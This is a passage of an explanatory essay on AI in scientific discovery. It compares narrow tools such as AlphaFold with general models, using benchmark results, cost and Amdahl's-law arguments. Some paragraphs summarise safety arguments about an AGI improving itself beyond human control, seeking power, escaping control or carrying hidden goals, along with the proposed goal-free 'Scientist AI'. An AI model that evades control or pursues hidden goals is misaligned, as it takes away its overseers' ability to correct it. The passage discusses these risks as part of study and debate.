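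Later information can also get into models meant to exclude it. Levine and colleagues report that Talkie, which was supposed to contain nothing from after 1930, has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to ignore everything after a certain date isn't reliable either.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an idea of how much a modern language model relies on already knowing the history. The model had to say which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, as relativity was of Lorentz's aether theory. It was right 87% of the time when it could see the names but 48% when the researchers replaced them, about what guessing would score (50%). Even then, it got relativity right every time because it could recognise the formula. The test had only five cases and the model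 was fairly small, so stronger models might do better.

The DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy thinks the obstacle is more fundamental. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by generalising from data, because there was hardly any, or by deduction, because deduction needs axioms and those were what he was looking for. Einstein described finding them as a jump from experience to axioms. Zahavy accepts that a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but says it is "structurally incapable" of the jump. He suggests giving AI a model of the physical world in which it can try things out, much as Einstein did in his thought experiment about a lift.

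The first part of this argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that a language model can't jump. A model can propose assumptions and test their consequences. The practical difficulty is knowing which of the many possible assumptions are worth testing.

### Who chooses the questions in 2026?

People chose the year's main mathematical questions, many of them long ago. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. In 1979, Leslie Valiant asked whether two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November 2026 that they are. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) concludes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. In physics, Nathaniel Craig suggested an approach to the decades-old problem of describing the Standard Model, the main theory of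 particles, on a grid of points, and GPT-6 Astra then did most of the detailed proof.

However, AI has taken over some of the work of specifying problems. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. VentureBeat notes that when Anthropic released its proof about VP and VNP, only AI systems had checked that match. Mullainathan, quoted by 科技日报, also sees "genuine conceptual progress" in May's AI result on Erdős's conjecture, because the AI introduced small new abstractions in reaching its answer. He adds that it was combining ideas already in the literature.

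Other systems are meant to choose their own questions. The AI Scientist, a 2024 program built on language models, generates ideas for machine-learning research, checks online whether they are new, runs the experiments and writes papers. Battleday and Gershman say it is arguably the first artificial scientist to address the hard problem. But people gave it the starting code, some sample ideas and the goal of reducing a model's error. Most of its ideas made small changes to methods that had already worked or combined them.

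The best evidence on how experts judge AI's research ideas comes from Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford. In 2024 they asked 49 language processing researchers to write one idea each, and had a language model generate ideas on the same topics. Another program rewrote all the ideas in a similar style, and 79 experts rated them without knowing which ones people had written. The experts gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ones, and may have thought them slightly less feasible. But of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on each topic, only about 200 were distinct.

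The Stanford team then recruited 43 researchers to carry out some of the ideas, and each spent more than 100 hours on one. When experts reviewed the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, and the AI's lead disappeared. The experts' first impressions of the ideas had been unreliable, so people may not be very good at recognising a promising question either. Both studies used a 2024 model, and current models may do better.

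These results fit the suggestion in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (Duraisamy, 2025) that the hard part may be judging hypotheses quickly rather than generating them. Duraisamy expects human judgement to be a permanent part of scientific AI, partly because the standards for judging a theory can change.

A program can learn some of that judgement from people, as Ludi did from players. In 2024, Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn had a language model write personal research suggestions for more than 100 leaders of research groups, who rated how interesting they found over 4,400 of them. A small neural network trained on the ratings could predict fairly well which suggestions the scientists would rate highly. The network needed no knowledge of how to do the research, but it had learned only what scientists already find interesting.

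## Could narrow tools and human scientists do without general AI?

People can choose the problems for a narrow system to work on. With AlphaFold, Urania and the halicin network, human scientists supplied the general intelligence and a program supplied the search or the predictions. Several writers, mainly for safety reasons, want science to continue this way with better tools instead of relying on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can.

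### Three proposals

Karl von Wendt makes the simplest argument for narrow tools in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*. He points out that nearly all technology so far is specialised. A car can't fly and a plane is no use for a trip to the supermarket, but together such machines would have looked magical in the 17th century. He expects many narrow AI systems, working with each other and with people, to cure most diseases and help invent new technologies.

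The physicist Max Tegmark calls AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable", according to Nextgov's *'Team Human' vs. AI* (2024). In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues instead for "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He wants governments to set safety standards for AI, as they do for drugs and aircraft. Jet engines must fail less than about once per million hours, and he thinks AGI developers should have to offer similar guarantees before they proceed.

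Tool AI isn't always narrow AI. Tegmark defines it by control rather than breadth, so a language model that people can reliably control might qualify. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, an essay with a similar proposal, explicitly allows some general systems, such as ones that answer questions but don't act.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes "comprehensive AI services", in which developers build specialised components, test them separately and combine them. This is possible because people value AI for services such as translating a text or proving a theorem, and no single service needs every ability. Drexler thinks this would often work better than training one system on everything. For example, a system that learned only from driving would rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, but a component that had learned about children in playgrounds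 could supply knowledge of how they behave.

However, Drexler's services include developing new services, and he expects AI to automate more and more of that work, so the general thinking isn't left to people. He says that the "comprehensive" in his proposal means much the same as the "general" in AGI. A service that could build a tool for any new scientific problem would probably have to understand many fields. His proposal avoids a single all-purpose agent, but the system as a whole still has general ability.

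### Safety without narrowness

Von Wendt expects an AGI to improve itself until people can no longer control it. AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so he sees no reason for it to protect itself or seek power. He admits that people could use narrow systems to build weapons, and that many narrow systems working together might start to behave like an AGI. Drexler has similar concerns.

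Another way to reduce the danger is to build a broad system that has no goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI could escape human control only if it had intelligence, the ability to act and goals of its own. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have broad intelligence but no goals, and would only report probabilities.

One part of the Scientist AI would suggest theories, T, to explain the data, D. The other would answer questions by averaging over the theories. In standard notation, the probability of an answer Y to a question X is

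$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

Suppose one theory of a disease has a probability of 0.7 and implies that a drug will work with probability 0.9. A rival theory has a probability of 0.3 and implies that the drug will work with probability 0.2. The system would report the drug's overall probability of working as 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. It could also help scientists choose experiments by predicting which results would best distinguish between the theories.

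In July 2026 LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio helps to lead, published a mathematical argument that training such a system is very unlikely to give it hidden goals. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the argument rests on assumptions that still need experimental tests. The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the system. If the design works, the danger of losing control would no longer be enough reason to restrict science to narrow tools. But scientists can use AlphaFold now, while the Scientist AI is still under development.

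### Will general systems get there first?

Bensinger strongly expects people to build general reasoners that can do all the work of one hard science before they build a narrow system that can. He reasons that evolution also produced general ability rather than a separate ability for each science.

The comparison with evolution has a weakness, because engineers can target chemistry directly, which evolution couldn't do. DeepMind targeted protein structure and succeeded years before general models could do much science. But Bensinger's prediction is about automating a whole field, and no narrow system has come close to that. General models had not done it by 2025 either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the best AI agent's score on PaperArena, a test of complete research tasks, as 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for experts with PhDs. Models have improved considerably since then.

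Hassabis thinks specialised models won't be enough for breakthroughs such as limitless clean energy. He wants general systems that find connections between subjects and suggest new hypotheses. They would still use narrow tools, so a model that needed a protein's structure could call AlphaFold. His early example is Google's AI co-scientist, in which several AI agents debate ideas. After analysing decades of literature, it arrived at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. This is good evidence that a general system can form a useful hypothesis, although people had already identified the question as worth asking.

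General models already use narrow tools in much the way Hassabis describes. Stanford HAI lists ChemToolAgent, which has access to 137 chemistry tools and answers chemistry questions better than GPT-4o, a general model from 2024. ChemAgents uses a general language model to control a robotic laboratory that makes and improves compounds. Claude's protein-design project also relied on specialised models. In each case, a general model does some of the work that von Wendt would leave to a scientist, such as deciding which tool to use and what to do with the result.

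### Which models do better on scientific tasks?

General language models usually do better than those specialised for science. In *SciTrust 2.0* (2025), all but one of the general models consistently did better on multiple-choice science questions, and the gap was wider on tests of logical reasoning. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested whether models could combine scientific knowledge with images and other details from real experiments. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four specialised ones averaged 25.0%. Intern-S2 Preview, the best-known new specialised model, scored 29.0%.

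These comparisons don't isolate the effect of specialisation. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) also found that strong general models set a high standard, but it warns that the astronomy models were not specialised versions of those models. They differed from the general models in size, training data and the quality of the model they started from. A fairer test would compare a strong model with a copy trained further on astronomy. The specialised models also have practical advantages, since an observatory can run them on its own computers, keep its data private and repeat an analysis with exactly the same model.

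*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models that reason step by step, reports that smaller specialised models often beat much larger general ones. It suggests that general models use much of their capacity for casual conversation and many languages, while a specialised model can use all of its capacity for the symbols and rules of one field. The survey may overstate how often this happens, because researchers who build a specialised model are more likely to publish if it beats the general ones.

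The results are easier to reconcile if we separate two kinds of specialist. One is a language model with extra training on scientific text, which must still read questions and reason about them as a general model does. The other works directly with one kind of data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and is often very strong. Stanford HAI reports that MSAPairformer, with only 111 million parameters (adjustable numbers in the network), beat the previous leaders on ProteinGym, a set of tests about proteins. GPN-Star, a DNA model with 200 million parameters, beat a model 200 times its size.

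Broad training can help with numerical data too. GPhyT, a model trained on simulations from several areas of physics, made predictions up to 29 times better than those of specialised models. It also handled some physical systems not in its training data. GPhyT can't read a paper or discuss an experiment, so it is narrow compared with a language model, but it seems to have gained from learning several related problems together.

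### The cost of a new tool for every question

Von Wendt concedes that many specialised systems may be harder and more expensive to develop than one general system. The comparison depends on the number of problems, N. If each narrow tool costs c, and a general model costs G to train and a to adapt to each problem, the general model is cheaper when

$$N > \frac{G}{c-a}$$

Suppose training a general model costs $1 billion, adapting it to each problem costs $100,000, and building a narrow tool for each problem costs $5 million. The general model becomes cheaper overall at the 205th problem. Most scientists don't have to cover the full training cost, because companies have already trained general models for other customers. A laboratory pays only a small part of that cost, so a general model can be cheaper even for a single problem, provided it does the job well enough.

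*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, by contrast, predicts that 1,000 different narrow networks would beat one AGI at any real business or military objective, given the same data and computing power. An AGI would need more training and more safety checks, and would use far more computing power for each answer. The prediction is plausible once somebody has divided the objective into 1,000 tasks and decided what each network should learn, but in science that may be most of the work.

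Drexler answers the cost objection by arguing that developers can reuse components and let AI automate much of the development. A narrow tool can also cost little per person if enough people need it. Hassabis says that more than three million researchers use the AlphaFold database. A specialised system makes most sense for a problem many scientists share, such as finding a protein's shape, and least sense for a question only one laboratory will ever ask.

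### Have narrow tools sped up science?

Scientists who use AI publish more, but their work covers a slightly smaller range of topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained to recognise papers that used AI found about 311,000 of them. Most of that period came before large language models, so the results mainly concern narrow tools.

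Researchers who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure the range of topics, the team converted each paper's title and abstract into a point, p, in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar subjects are close together. For a sample of n papers, they found the centre and measured the distance to the farthest paper:

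$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad \text{range} = \max_i \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

One unusual paper can determine this distance, but the team compared medians over 1,000 samples in each field. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. Later papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often, which suggests that fewer of them built on each other's work.

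The amount of available data seemed to explain where scientists used AI, whereas funding priorities did not. If narrow tools work best where data are plentiful, scientists who rely on them have a reason to avoid questions with little data, including many about how things began. Hao and colleagues can't fully establish that AI caused the differences, since more ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt it. But the gap in output remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers.

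AlphaFold instead widened the range of topics that scientists study. In July 2021 DeepMind released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins at once. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that already had a laboratory structure with proteins that had none. After the release, basic research on the proteins without a laboratory structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on the others. AlphaFold probably had this effect because it supplied predictions where laboratory data were missing, while many other tools can only analyse data that scientists already have.

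AlphaFold's effect on speed is less clear. Hill and Stein found that the overall rate at which laboratories determine structures has hardly changed. Scientists seem to use the predictions to help with experiments rather than replace them. Hill and Stein also found no sign so far that early-stage drug development has turned to the newly predicted proteins.

The Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found a more favourable figure when it studied AlphaFold's influence using 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. Google DeepMind (2025) says this analysis suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. Both findings could be true. AlphaFold's users may have switched from familiar proteins to novel ones without determining more structures in total, or the most productive laboratories may have been the first to adopt it. The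 Innovation Growth Lab measured an association, which can't rule out the second explanation.

### When people become the bottleneck

A faster tool speeds up only the part of a project that uses it. The neuroscientist Tim Requarth, in *AI won't fix a broken system*, repeats another writer's comparison with a road where the delay comes from a tollbooth, so adding lanes doesn't help. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If a tool makes a fraction p of the work s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

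$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In a hypothetical year-long project, searching for candidates takes three months, reading and deciding take another three, and experiments take six. A narrow tool that made the search 100 times faster would cut the total to about nine months. A general system that also did the reading and deciding 100 times faster would cut it to about six. After that, neither kind of AI could save much more time unless it also sped up the experiments or made some of them unnecessary.

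Human attention therefore limits the narrow-tool approach more than it limits general AI, but experiments limit both. Stanford HAI notes that AI can propose many more drug molecules than scientists can test, and that clinical trials still take years. A general system might save some of this time by judging better what to test, but people could also improve their own judgement. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, predict that better AI will raise productivity more when a larger share of scientists are experts in using it.

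Keep The Future Human accepts that curing diseases would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost", but considers the delay worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. That judgement depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how many people would die while waiting for cures. Someone could agree that general AI would speed up science and still prefer to do without it.

### A test for a research problem

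Whether a narrow tool and a scientist are enough for a particular problem depends largely on four conditions: the search space is fixed, proposed solutions can be scored easily and reliably, there are enough data or a simulator that can produce them, and a person can state the question precisely.

| Problem | Fixed search space? | Cheap scorer? | Enough data? | Can someone pose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
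| Designing a gravitational-wave detector | Yes | Yes, a simulator | Yes, from the simulator | Yes |
| Predicting a protein's shape | Yes | Yes, during training | Yes | Yes |
| Finding new stable crystals | Mostly | Yes, but it misses disorder | Yes | Yes |
| Finding the exponent of matrix multiplication | No | Only for a finished formal proof | Few similar proofs | Yes |
| Explaining neutrinos that seem faster than light | No | No | No | Only in part |

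For the first two problems, a narrow tool and a scientist are enough. The crystal problem also needs a chemist, or a broader AI, to notice what the scorer leaves out. The question about the exponent was precise, but its proof needed ideas from several areas of mathematics, and a general model is a better choice for work like that. Physicists could ask why the neutrinos had arrived early, but they didn't know at first whether the question was about physics or equipment. Answering it takes a person or an AI that knows about both.

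When a problem has no scorer, a network trained on laboratory results can sometimes serve as one, as it did in the search for halicin. A problem can also become suitable for a narrow tool over time. In 1980 biologists had determined fewer than a hundred protein structures, far too few to train a system like AlphaFold. Collecting enough took another four decades of laboratory work.
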